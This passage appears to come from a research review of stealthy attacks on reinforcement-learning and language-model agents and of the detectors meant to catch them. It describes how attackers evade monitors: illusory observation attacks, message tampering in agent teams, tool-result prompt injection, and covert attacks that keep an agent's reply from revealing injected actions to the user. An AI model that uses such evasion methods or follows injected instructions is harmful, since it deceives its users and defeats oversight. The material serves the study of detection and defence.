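If the detector knows which steps to suspect, the total evidence is roughly the number of changes multiplied by the evidence from each. Three obvious changes that contribute 4 each total 12, while a hundred subtle ones at 0.05 each total 5. A detector with a threshold of 9.2 ($\ln 10{,}000$) would probably catch the attacker who made three changes and miss the one who made a hundred.

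Random timing makes an attack harder to detect, because any step could be one the attacker changed. Russo and Proutiere prove that the evidence per step is at most the average over the attacker's possible choices, and it can be much less. The next table applies the same formulas to an attacker who removes three items from the shop's order on randomly chosen days.

| Chance of an attack each day | Evidence per day | Days to detection | Altered orders by then |
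|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 13 | 13 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 52 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 1,030 | 103 |

Attacking a tenth as often makes the delay before the alarm almost eighty times as long, so the attacker can make about eight times as many changes in that time. This supports the usual assumption in one respect, because attacking less often makes each change of a given size safer for the attacker.

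However, the attacker who makes changes less often also does less damage per day, so a fair comparison has to hold the damage fixed. An attacker who removes one item every day takes as much from the shop as one who removes three items on a random third of the days. The evidence per day is 0.086 for the first attacker and 0.085 for the second. The detector would find either one after about 108 days, when the first would have altered 107 orders and the second 36. In this example, the number of changes barely affects stealth once the damage is the same.

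Rare attacks also have less of an advantage if the defender can predict their timing. For example, if the attacker uses the preference-gap rule, the defender can compute the same gap from the victim's network to find which steps to examine. The defender could then vary the alarm threshold over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) varies the threshold because an attack does more damage at some times than at others, and finds that this gives a better trade-off between detection delay and false alarms than a fixed threshold.

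### Three changes in a short run

The delay formula assumes that an attack continues once it has started and that the system settles into a steady pattern. Neither assumption holds when an attacker has an intervention budget of three. If the attacker changes three of an agent's twenty inputs, an alarm that takes 92 steps would come too late.

CUSUM may lose the evidence of such an attack before the attack is complete. In the shop, each ordinary day tends to push the score towards zero, so an attacker who leaves long gaps between changes starts almost afresh each time. Even without gaps, three changes would each need to add about 3.1 to the score to reach a threshold of 9.2, which means each altered result would have to be more than twenty times as likely under attack as in a normal run. Changes that blatant are easy to imagine, but an attacker who avoids them could make three changes with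 little risk of being caught by a detector of this kind.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study attacks that happen only some of the time. The attacker watches a system and builds a model of it, then takes control and sends the agent false readings from the model. The agent already has estimates of the total reward that follows each action. For every combination of state and action, the detector checks whether the rewards and next states match those estimates on average. It raises an alarm if any average mismatch is too large for the agent's own errors to explain.

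They prove that this detector reliably catches the attack in the long run, without false alarms, if

$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar\epsilon.$$

Here $\nu$ is the attack rate, $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest average mismatch the false readings cause for any state and action, $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later, and $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the agent's errors. With $\gamma=0.4$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.14. The guarantee then covers attack rates above 70% if $\Phi_{\min}$ is 0.2, and rates above 10% if it is 1.4.

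Because the detector averages over all steps, halving the attack rate has the same effect on this condition as halving the mismatch. An agent that learns for longer makes smaller errors, which lets the detector catch rarer attacks. But the theorem concerns runs that go on indefinitely, where any fixed number of interventions gives an attack rate of zero. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch an attacker with a budget of three changes, however large they are. In Rani and Franceschetti's simulations, an agent moves along a line of eleven positions. The simulations test how long the agent and the attacker need to learn, but they do not vary the attack rate.

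Real detectors usually have much less information than the theory assumes. CUSUM needs the probability of every observation both with and without the attack. Russo and Proutiere also tried a detector that estimates the attack's effects from recent observations, but it still needs a model of how the environment normally behaves. Such a model is realistic for an inventory, but nobody can write down the probability of the next web page an agent will read.

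*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how poorly detectors can perform in practice, though it studies changes in the environment rather than attacks. The researchers altered the reward function while a team of agents was learning and ran detectors on the results. One detector noticed the change sooner than its rival but raised hundreds of alarms before and after it, which would make it hard to use. In another case, only one of three runs triggered an alarm, long after the change.

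The shop's attacker also alters actions, whereas most attacks on game-playing agents alter observations. Russo and Proutiere leave attacks on observations to future work. Franzmeyer and colleagues later found that automated checks or people could detect existing attacks of that kind.

### Tests with working detectors

A direct test of the usual assumption that fewer changes are harder to detect would hold the kind of change and the total damage constant, vary the number of changes, and measure how often a detector flags attacked runs at a fixed false-alarm rate. Several experiments come close but don't isolate the number of changes.

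Lin and colleagues varied the attack rate from 0 to 100% in tests of their 2017 frame-predicting detector, but only to measure how well the agent played with the detector's help. They also argued, without testing it, that an attacker who knows about the detector could start altering frames earlier to spoil its predictions, but would then have to alter more frames than the attack itself needs, which should make the attack easier to detect. If they are right, a detector that uses the history of a run can raise the number of changes an attacker has to make.

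*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies attacks on agents in a power system and checks whether all the altered observations from one run are plausible together. The researchers compare them as a group with normal observations and check how quickly the values change from one observation to the next. If the attack looks implausible, they make each change smaller, rather than making fewer changes, until it passes. They call the size of each change the "adversarial budget". They count an attack as feasible only if it passes and still does significant harm.

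Making fewer changes can even expose an attack. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who is already disrupting a water system and alters sensor readings to hide the disruption. The detector is a neural network trained to reproduce normal readings, and it raises an alarm when it reproduces the current ones badly.

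An attacker can try to hide the disruption by replaying readings from an earlier, normal day, but Erba and colleagues found that this increased the number of alarms if the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the readings. Water levels, flows and pump settings depend on each other, so a few old readings clash with the live ones. When the attacker instead chose values that fitted the rest of the system, altering 4 of 82 sensors was enough to cut the share of attacked moments that the detector caught from 68% to 12%.

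Erba and colleagues count sensors rather than steps in a run, but the same problem could affect an attacker who alters only a few steps. If an agent reads a false search result and then a genuine one that contradicts it, the contradiction may reveal the attack. Altering both results would use more of the budget but might be safer for the attacker.

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tested a timed attack on industrial equipment that mixes liquids in a tank. The attacker delays messages between the controller and the valves, so the valves open or close slightly too late. One learning agent decides when to attack and how long the delays last, and another picks which messages to delay. Pasikhani and colleagues used the preference-gap rule to find promising moments to attack.

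The cautious strategy, "Low & Slow", caused an average error of 3% in the controlled values, and the bold one, "Smash & Grab", caused 9%. The table shows how much of each attack five neural-network detectors caught, depending on how much the attacker knew about the detectors.

| Attacker's knowledge of the detectors | Bold strategy | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 69–70% |
| Partial | About 60% | 28–37% |
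| Full | About 0.2% | 0.1% or less |

(With partial knowledge, the paper lists 29% for one detector under the bold strategy. That doesn't fit the other scores for the same test, which imply 59%.)

Knowledge of the detectors mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Caution made a large difference only for attackers with partial knowledge. Those who knew nothing about the detectors gained almost nothing from it, and those who knew everything could act boldly and still be almost undetectable.

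False alarms make even that difference hard to interpret. Their number can be calculated from the detectors' precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With a partly informed attacker, for every 100 attacked samples, one detector caught 60 and raised 58 false alarms under the bold strategy, and caught 28 and raised 24 under the cautious one. If both tests had the same mix of attacked and normal samples, the detector was simply raising fewer alarms of every kind under the cautious strategy. Its alarms were also slightly more likely to be correct under that strategy. With an uninformed attacker, the same detector caught 70 and raised 68 false alarms, so its warnings were of little use against either strategy.

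The detectors could catch more attacks when the attacker had not practised on them. Detectors of the same five types caught 84 to 99% of an attack that delayed messages at random. After Pasikhani and colleagues retrained them on examples of the new attacks, the detectors caught 43 to 50% of the cautious attack by a partly informed attacker, but still no more than 8% of either attack by a fully informed attacker.

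The two strategies differ in boldness as well as timing, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of delays. The cautious attacker also did a third as much damage as the bolder one. Its approach is nearly the opposite of working within a small intervention budget, since it relies on slight disturbances that add up over time, while an attacker with only three interventions needs each one to have a large effect.

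## Attacks that keep observations statistically normal (2022–2025)

In the shop example, the attacker who removed one item from every order could alter about a hundred orders before a good detector raised an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues take this idea much further with illusory attacks, in which the attacker may alter every observation in a run as long as the run still looks normal to the victim. They compare this to thieves feeding recorded footage to a surveillance camera, and to the Stuxnet malware, which did something similar to an industrial control panel.

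### A limit on the whole run

Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does in a normal run, and let $P_\nu$ be the distribution when an attacker with strategy $\nu$ alters the observations. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack solves

$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P_0,P_\nu)\le\epsilon,$$

where $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$. In a perfect illusory attack the KL divergence is exactly zero, but the true states and rewards still differ from those of a normal run.

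Pinsker's inequality implies that a detector looking at one run can have a detection rate at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ above its false-alarm rate. With $\epsilon=0.02$ the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so a detector that flags 3% of normal runs catches at most 13% of attacked ones. With $\epsilon=0$ any detector flags attacked and normal runs equally often. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, a defender who can pool many runs does better, because the evidence adds up.

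The divergence here is an average over normal runs, whereas the delay of a CUSUM detector depends on an average over attacked runs. If 95% of attacked runs look perfectly normal and the other 5% contain an observation that is impossible in a normal run, the divergence is about 0.05 when averaged over normal runs but infinite when averaged over attacked runs. A small $\epsilon$ therefore keeps exposure rare, but a run that does expose the attacker may prove the attack beyond doubt.

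### 200 false observations in 300 runs

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. The victim starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and must choose the action that suits it. Its average reward is 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 under a perfect illusory attack. If wrong actions give no reward, these averages imply that the right action gives 2 in the rarer state and 1/2 in the more common one.

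Suppose there are 300 runs, of which 100 start in the rare state and 200 in the common one. Without an attack, the victim earns $100\times2+200\times\tfrac12=300$, or 1 per run. An unrestricted attacker always shows the victim the wrong state, so the victim always chooses wrongly and earns nothing. But the victim then sees the rare state 200 times instead of 100, which a detector could eventually flag.

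Of 300 runs, 100 start in the rare state and 200 in the common one. The perfect attacker shows the victim the common state in all 100 rare-state runs and the rare state in 100 of the common-state runs. The victim therefore sees each state as often as it would without an attack. It chooses correctly only in the 100 runs where it sees the true state, and in those runs the right action gives a reward of 1/2. The total reward is 50, an average of 1/6 per run.

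The table adds an attack in between, which shows the rare state in 150 of the 200 common-state runs.

| Attack | False observations in 300 runs | Times the victim sees the rare state | KL divergence per run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect illusory | 200 | 100 | 0 | 1/6 |
| In between | 250 | 150 | 0.057 | 1/12 |
| Unrestricted | 300 | 200 | 0.23 | 0 |

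(The table uses natural logarithms. Franzmeyer and colleagues give about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, which is closer to the 0.10 one gets with base-ten logarithms.)

A detector allowed one false alarm every 10,000 runs would take about 40 runs to detect the unrestricted attack and about 156 to detect the intermediate one, according to the CUSUM delay formula. It would never reliably detect the perfect attack, even though two thirds of the observations are false, because the observations contain no evidence of the attack.

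The environment's randomness limits how much an attacker can change while keeping the observation statistics exactly normal. If the rarer of two starting states has probability $p$, every false report of the common state needs a matching false report of the rare one, so at most a fraction $2p$ of runs can contain a false report. That is two thirds when $p=1/3$ but only 2% when $p=0.01$. In a completely predictable environment, any change the attacker makes is detectable.

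### Training an attacker to stay plausible

For larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacker receives the true state and everything it has shown the victim so far, then chooses the next observation. It is rewarded when the victim loses reward and penalized for divergence. Whenever the estimated divergence exceeds $\epsilon$, the training procedure increases the weight of this penalty, so the attacker learns to diverge less. Yu and colleagues similarly penalized each intervention, but they had to fix the size of the penalty in advance.

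A count is easier to train with than the divergence because each intervention adds one to the total. The divergence isn't a sum of separate terms for each step, since whether an observation looks normal depends on what the victim saw before it. Computing it exactly would also require averaging over every true run that could have led to a given sequence of false observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead use a rough upper bound, estimated from one sample at a time and averaged over recent runs.

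Their perfect attacks need no training. In CartPole, the victim pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The starting states are symmetric around the centre, so the attacker can begin by showing the victim the mirror image of the true one. The attacker then feeds the victim's actions into a simulator and shows it the simulated results. Every observation is false, but the sequence follows the game's dynamics. The victim keeps the simulated pole balanced while its pushes knock over the real one.

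### Two attacks that stand out and two that don't

The experiments used the control tasks CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. For comparison, Franzmeyer and colleagues ran SA-MDP, an attack that learns by trial and error which changes hurt the victim most. In CartPole, they also ran the attack that Kumar and colleagues had used to test their guarantees. Neither attack has to keep the observations consistent over time.

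An earlier version of the paper used a simple detector built on a small neural network, which learned from normal runs to predict the next observation from the current one and the victim's action. The detector flagged a run if a prediction was too far off, and the researchers set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 3%. The learned attack in this version, a forerunner of the $\epsilon$-illusory attack, aimed to make each observation follow plausibly from the last.

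The table gives the results for three of the tasks. All attacks except the perfect one had the same cap on the size of their changes.

| Task | Attack | Runs flagged | Victim's reward | Reward lost | Loss counting only unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | None | 3.1% | 500 | | |
| | Kumar and colleagues | 95.2% | 18 | 482 | 23 |
| | SA-MDP | 99.7% | 9 | 491 | 1 |
| | Learned illusory | 3.7% | 9 | 491 | 473 |
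| | Perfect illusory | 3.1% | 30 | 470 | 455 |
| Pendulum | None | 3.2% | −189 | | |
| | SA-MDP | 97.7% | −1,387 | 1,198 | 28 |
| | Learned illusory | 4.9% | −1,170 | 981 | 933 |
| | Perfect illusory | 3.6% | −1,205 | 1,015 | 979 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 3.1% | 2,595 | | |
| | SA-MDP | 97.1% | −1,644 | 4,238 | 123 |
| | Learned illusory | 4.7% | −179 | 2,774 | 2,643 |
| | Perfect illusory | 3.3% | 6 | 2,589 | 2,503 |

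The last column multiplies the lost reward by the share of runs that escaped the detector, because the paper gives the attacker no credit for a detected run. This favors the defender because it treats every detected attack as prevented. The CartPole agent earns one point for each step the pole stays up, so a score of 9 means the pole fell after only nine steps. The victim would have to detect the attack and respond within that time to prevent the fall.

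Franzmeyer and colleagues presented the 2024 version at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It used a stronger published anomaly detector combined with CUSUM, again with a 3% false-alarm rate. They did 200 runs for each of five random seeds. The detector caught nearly all runs under the two ordinary attacks and very few under the $\epsilon$-illusory one.

In its original form, Kumar and colleagues' attack skips steps where a wrong action would do little harm, so it is the closest in these tests to an attack with an intervention budget. With a tighter size cap, it lowered the CartPole score only from 500 to 485, but the detector still flagged 96% of the runs. An attacker who replaced the whole run with a simulation evaded the same detector.

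In CartPole, altering fewer observations makes the attacker easier to catch, unless each change is small enough to pass as a prediction error. The physics is fully predictable, so if an attacker alters one observation in the middle of a run, the cart seems to jump off its path and back, which gives the detector two transitions that don't fit. Three isolated changes produce six such transitions, while a false run that obeys the physics from beginning to end produces none.

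A weakness of this comparison is that the ordinary attacks weren't designed to avoid detection, while in the 2024 version the researchers set $\epsilon$ for each task to suit the detector's sensitivity. Pasikhani and colleagues found that knowing the detector can matter far more than being cautious. We therefore can't tell from the experiments how well an attacker who knew the detector but had only three interventions would have done.

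### Ten people watching videos

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate students who didn't know the study's purpose first watched one normal video each of CartPole and Pendulum. They then watched a random mix of normal and attacked runs and judged whether each showed the same system as the first videos. The question didn't mention attacks.

The students, who were untrained, recognised the two ordinary attacks with high accuracy, which suggests that a size cap had not made those attacks inconspicuous. They accepted videos of the $\epsilon$-illusory attack about as often as normal videos, with no statistically significant difference. This second finding is weaker, because a test with only ten people and short videos could easily have missed a moderate difference.

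### What stealth costs the attacker

Attacks that stay plausible usually do less harm. In HalfCheetah, the two illusory attacks reduced the victim's reward by 60 to 65% as much as SA-MDP did. With a tighter size cap, SA-MDP did 85% of the greatest possible damage on average across the tasks, compared with 55% for the learned illusory attack and 57% for the perfect one. In CartPole, staying plausible barely reduced the damage, probably because the pole falls so easily that the attacker doesn't need extra freedom. The perfect attack did poorly in Hopper. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the robot's foot moves in much the same way whatever the robot observes.

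The perfect attacks also have to begin with the first observation. The physics in these tasks is predictable, so the starting state is the only thing the victim can't predict. An attacker who starts mid-run can no longer show the victim a mirror image, because it can already estimate roughly where the pole is.

The attacker also needs extensive access. They must see the true state and the victim's actions, replace every observation in time, and have an accurate simulator of the environment. To learn an attack, they must also train it against the victim. The learned attacks in the earlier version needed three million training steps and took about twice as long to train as SA-MDP. The victims of these attacks also never observed their true reward during a run. A victim with access to that reward would soon detect its poor performance, even if its observations looked normal.

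An untampered sensor creates a similar problem for the attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested two versions of CartPole, one in which the attacker could not alter the victim's reading of the cart and one in which it could not alter the reading of the pole. Victims trained under attack learned to make good use of the unaltered reading. The pole's true position helped more than the cart's, as one would expect when the task is to balance the pole. Making the victim's policy more robust helped little when the attacker could make large changes. Random smoothing improved the results by 15% on average and training against attackers by 8%, compared with 61% and 10% when the changes were smaller. A defender who can make only one improvement might do better to protect a single informative sensor than to make the policy more robust.

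### Hiding which environment the agent is in

*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) describes an attack that the victim can't reverse even if it knows the attacker's strategy. Some attacks can be reversed with that knowledge. For example, if an attacker always swaps left and right, the victim can swap them back. Lu, Lai and Xu's attack happens during training and is designed to keep the victim from learning which of several possible environments it will later face.

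In a military example, one side sends a few drones to find out whether the other has a strong air defence. The defender tosses a coin to decide whether to show one during the test, borrowing a system if necessary. The side with the drones initially thought there was a 50% chance that the defence was strong, and it still thinks so whatever it sees, even if it knows about the coin.

Let $X$ be the true environment and $Y$ the one the victim seems to be training in. The attacker chooses the probability of each $Y$ for each $X$ so as to solve

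$$\min\; I(X;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(X\to Y)\big]\le B,$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much $Y$ reveals about $X$, and $C$ is the cost of making $X$ look like $Y$. This is the form of a problem in rate-distortion theory, which studies how little information a signal can carry for a given amount of error. $B$ limits the average cost and doesn't count interventions.

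A victim that can't identify its environment can't reliably choose the best policy for it. Lu, Lai and Xu prove a minimum loss using Fano's inequality, which relates missing information to the chance of guessing wrongly. If there are six equally likely environments and the victim has learned nothing, the inequality puts the chance of a wrong guess at 61% or more, and the exact chance is five in six. If each environment has a different best policy, the victim's average loss is at least the chance of a wrong guess times the smallest loss that any wrong policy would cause.

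One worked example is a small task with three states, three actions and two equally likely environments. The attacker's cost was 1.5 for making the first environment look like the second and 2 for the reverse. The victim's loss rose with the attacker's budget until the average cost reached 0.711, then levelled off at about 44.3% of the value the victim could have obtained without an attack.

Tossing a fair coin in this task would use an average budget of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1.5+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot2=0.875$. Always showing the second environment also reveals nothing and needs only 0.75, the smallest budget that does so. The attack therefore doesn't have to be random, as long as what the victim sees doesn't depend on the truth. The loss reaches its maximum at a budget slightly below 0.75, presumably because a victim with very little information already adopts the same compromise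 policy as one with none.

Here too, an average budget is looser than a cap. Every deception in this task uses at least 1.5 of the budget, so a cap of 0.711 on each one would prevent them all. A deception can also involve a huge number of changes. For example, the attacker can relabel the states at random and apply the new labels to every observation throughout training.

Lu, Lai and Xu contrast their method with illusory attacks, which happen after training and limit how different the observations look. Their own attack doesn't need to be secret, but it does need a victim that stops learning when training ends. In the three-state task, every action leads to a different state in each of the two environments, so the victim could identify its environment from a single unaltered observation after its first move. The loss of 44.3% depends on the victim ignoring that observation.

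### The case for counting changes

Illusory attacks show that an attacker can make many changes without getting caught, so staying hidden doesn't necessarily require a low intervention budget. Counting changes is still useful because a limit on how far observations diverge from normal is very hard to apply outside small simulations.

Measuring divergence requires a model of normal behaviour. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that this quickly gets harder as observations contain more values. With a general-purpose method and $N$ samples, the error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-4/(4+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an observation. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as much data when $d=1$ and about 178,000 times as much when $d=17$, the largest $d$ in their four tasks. Counting changes, by contrast, only requires comparing what the search engine returned with what the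 agent received.

A count is also easy to enforce, since the software running an experiment can refuse a fourth change if the limit is three. It can't do the same for divergence, which depends on all the runs that an attacker's strategy might produce, so no single run can show that the attacker broke the limit. Counts are also easier to compare across studies. If two research groups each allow three altered tool results, both attackers had the same number of chances, even if those chances were worth more in one task than in the other. Readers can learn little from two equal values of $\epsilon$ unless the groups estimated them in the same way.

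The two limits also suit different attackers. An attacker who controls everything an agent sees, and can simulate its surroundings, can build a complete false world. This isn't possible for someone who controls only one of several websites the agent reads, so a small budget may fairly describe what they can do.

An experiment with an intervention budget can also measure stealth by reporting how often a particular detector flags the attack at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even Franzmeyer and colleagues judged their attacks by this measure.

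## Language-model agents with no limit on the number of changes (2025–2026)

Researchers can count the changes an attacker makes to what a game-playing agent sees, and measure how large each one is. They can also count changes to the text an agent reads, but the size of those changes is much harder to define. Several attacks on language-model agents nevertheless set no limit on the number of changes and rely on making each altered item look harmless.

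### When the altered item is text

Text has no equivalent of a pixel distance. Counting changed words doesn't measure how much the meaning changed, since deleting "not" can reverse a sentence and a paraphrase can change every word but keep the meaning. Researchers often compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that detectors built on embeddings leave attackers a large range of nearly normal messages they can send undetected.

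A fluent message can also be wrong. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, corrupted the messages of one agent in each of six code-writing teams. On average, the teams solved 64.7% of the problems without errors, 47.8% with syntax errors, and 39.1% with semantic errors, such as starting a loop at the wrong number. Two thirds of the difference between the two kinds of error came from one team that ran its code through a compiler, which catches syntax errors but not faulty logic.

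Other agents may notice an error and correct it. In one conversation, Huang and colleagues inserted an error next to a mistake an agent had already made. A second agent complained about the inserted error, and the rewrite fixed both, so the intervention helped the team. However, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes tests with 15,882 communication faults, of which 89.4% affected the team's later work and 80.2% ended in failure. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a single wrong message made agents abandon up to 32% of their correct answers, even though they had enough evidence to keep them.

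### Every altered message must pass

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, treat stealth as a property of each message. Their attacker controls some of the links between agents and can replace a message $m$ with an altered one, $m'$. Let $\Phi$ measure how well the team does its task $G$, let $S$ be the team's final state without an attack and $\tilde S$ its final state under attack, and let $Z$ be the set of altered messages. The attacker solves

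$$\max\;\Phi(S,G)-\Phi(\tilde S,G)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(m')=0\;\text{ for every }(m\to m')\in Z,$$

where $f(m')$ is 1 if the detector flags the message and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing limits the size of $Z$. (Evo-Attacker, a later attack led by the same first author, does have a limit.) Illusory attacks also allow any number of changes, but the whole run has to look normal. Here a series of messages may look suspicious when read together, as long as no single one does.

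Yan and colleagues' attack, MAST, uses a language model to choose which agent to mislead and how in each round of conversation, or to do nothing. The researchers train this model by searching through possible sequences of moves, estimating the damage from each, and teaching the model to prefer the more damaging ones. A separate step rewrites the message and must keep it close to the original on two similarity scores. If it can't, the attacker leaves the message unchanged.

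An attacker with no limit on changes may still choose to make few. In an example with a physics question, MAST altered messages in the first two rounds and skipped the third to reduce the risk of detection. The team still agreed on a wrong answer.

The tests used teams that discussed a task as equals, passed messages along a chain, or worked in a hierarchy. The teams' tasks included programming, research and exam questions. The agents and the detector ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The detector checked whether each message suited its sender, whether it was relevant to the task, and whether it contained anything malicious. The table shows the range of results across 18 combinations of team and task. AiTM is an earlier attack that replaces messages with openly persuasive ones, and AutoInject is the method Huang and colleagues used to insert errors.

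| Attack | Attacker's goal reached | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | 72–95% | 68–83% |
| AiTM, targeted version | 48–82% | 30–49% |
| AutoInject | 17–37% | 62–77% |

Hierarchical teams had been the most resilient in Huang and colleagues' experiments, probably because an agent at the top compares several answers. But MAST succeeded slightly more often against hierarchical teams than against others, which suggests that an attacker who plans can get past this kind of checking.

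When Yan and colleagues removed the limit on changes of meaning, the stealth score fell by 20 to 25 points, while the success rate changed by less than five points in either direction. This test is the best evidence that stealth depends on the content of each change, and it also shows that disguising each message had little effect on the attack's success.

However, the results don't satisfy the constraint in the formula, because the stealth score would be 100% if every altered message had passed. Yan and colleagues' only explanation of the score is that they ran the detector on all the messages. If the score is the share of altered messages that pass, then at 80%, ten independent changes would all escape detection only 11% of the time. Even a detector that catches only a fifth of altered messages therefore gives the attacker a reason to alter fewer of them.

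The results tables also list success and stealth separately, so a run may count as a success even if the detector flagged it. They don't show how many messages MAST altered or how often the detector flagged normal ones. MAST sets its own goal for each task and succeeds if that goal appears in the team's output. Yan and colleagues credit its lead on complex tasks partly to this freedom to choose goals, so the comparison with attacks that have fixed goals is less informative.

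MAST reached its goal 63 to 86% of the time when the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper calls the drops marginal, but on exam questions in a chain of agents, success fell from 82% to 64% with GPT-4o. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

### How reliable the detectors are

*Is Monitoring Enough?* (2026) tested two existing attacks on group discussions against three detectors that evaluate one message at a time. The detectors caught at least 93.5% of the malicious messages, but only 3.5 to 7.1% after the researchers modified the attacks for stealth. The modified attacks did limited damage, lowering the group's accuracy by at most 7.6 percentage points.

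False alarms are also a serious problem. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model acting as a judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. At that rate, altered messages with a stealth score of 56% could be no more conspicuous than normal ones. MAST's scores are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Lun and colleagues propose a defence that sends each message along several routes and accepts it, regardless of its content, only if more than half of the routes deliver identical copies. An attacker who controls fewer than half of the routes can't get even a small, innocent-looking edit accepted, and attack success fell to 0% in their tests. The defence stops tampering between agents, but it can't help if a tool result was already false when the tool sent it.

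### Hiding from the agent, the filter or the user

An attack through a tool result has to get past the agent itself, which may refuse an instruction that has nothing to do with its task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTools*, therefore choose a harmful action that resembles what the agent would probably do next. From records of normal runs, they estimate how often one tool follows another:

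$$P(\text{tool } j\mid\text{tool } i)=\frac{\text{times } j \text{ followed } i}{\text{times any tool followed } i}.$$

The attacker sees the agent's latest tool call, predicts the next one, and picks the harmful tool closest in meaning to that prediction. If the agent is ordering coffee, for example, a money transfer is a closer match than deleting files.

Without a detector, the AdapTools attack succeeded in 20 to 35% of runs with three 2025 models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and in 44 to 69% with three small open models. The best earlier attack succeeded in 9 to 22% of runs with the first group and 30 to 47% with the second. Two detectors typically cut AdapTools' success rate by a third to a half.

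Choosing tools that fit the agent's task explains only part of AdapTools' improvement. When Wang and colleagues turned off this selection, the attack success rate fell from 26.1% to 21.4% with GPT-4.1 and from 60.6% to 52.7% with the small model Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with their analysis of why earlier attacks failed against Qwen3-8B. The agent rejected only 8.7% of them as unrelated to its task and 29.3% as security risks. Most of AdapTools' advantage probably comes from the other half of the method, which learns from the agent's reasons for refusing.

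Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*, focus on evading filters that detect unusual text. Their attacker runs an outside tool that works normally until people trust it, then starts adding instructions to its responses. These instructions have to read like the tool's usual output because some filters flag any text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against four undefended models and more than half the time against four defences.

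Even if an injected instruction gets past the agent and the filters, the agent may tell the user what it did. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack covert if the agent's final reply doesn't reveal it and overt if it does. The usual success rate is the sum of the covert and overt rates. An earlier version presented at the ICML conference, *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, introduced this distinction with tests on three models.

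Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks. In 71% of the overt ones, the injected action was the last thing the agent did before replying. In 68% of the covert ones, the agent returned to the user's task before replying. An agent's reply tends to describe its latest work, so the researchers built an attack that steers the agent back to the user's request and needs only one altered tool result. The table shows its results in 949 test cases per model, without defences.

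| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Covert | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 9.4% |

An older attack on the Llama model succeeded almost as often (32.1%) but was covert in only 2.6% of cases. Both attacks alter the same number of tool results, so neither that number nor the success rate measures how likely the user is to find out.

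Defences affect the overall success rate and the covert success rate differently. With Qwen3, a detector that screens tool results cut the attack's success from 55.4% to 12.4%, but about three fifths of the remaining successes were still covert. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results didn't reduce overall success at all, but covert successes fell from 36.0% to 21.0% because the agent more often told the user what it had done.

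An attack counts as covert here if another language model judges that the agent's final reply does not reveal it. The user sees only that reply, and the conversation ends there. Anyone who read a log of the agent's actions would still see the attack. The four models all date from 2024 or 2025.

### Attacks spread over many turns

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test attacks that unfold gradually. Their benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. In some tasks the user is the attacker, and in others the attacker plants text in emails, web pages or product descriptions. One type of attack, task injection, breaks a harmful task into steps and links them to the user's request through harmless-looking actions. The attacker adapts to the agent's responses and has at most five turns.

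This cap works much like an intervention budget, although it isn't meant for stealth. When Jiang and colleagues raised it from zero to five, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o rose to about 80%. Against Qwen-3, the success rate levelled off at about 90% after three turns. The next table compares task injection with a standard attack that uses a single injected message. The last column shows results with a detector that checks the text of each tool result.

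| Model | One message | Up to five turns | Up to five turns, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
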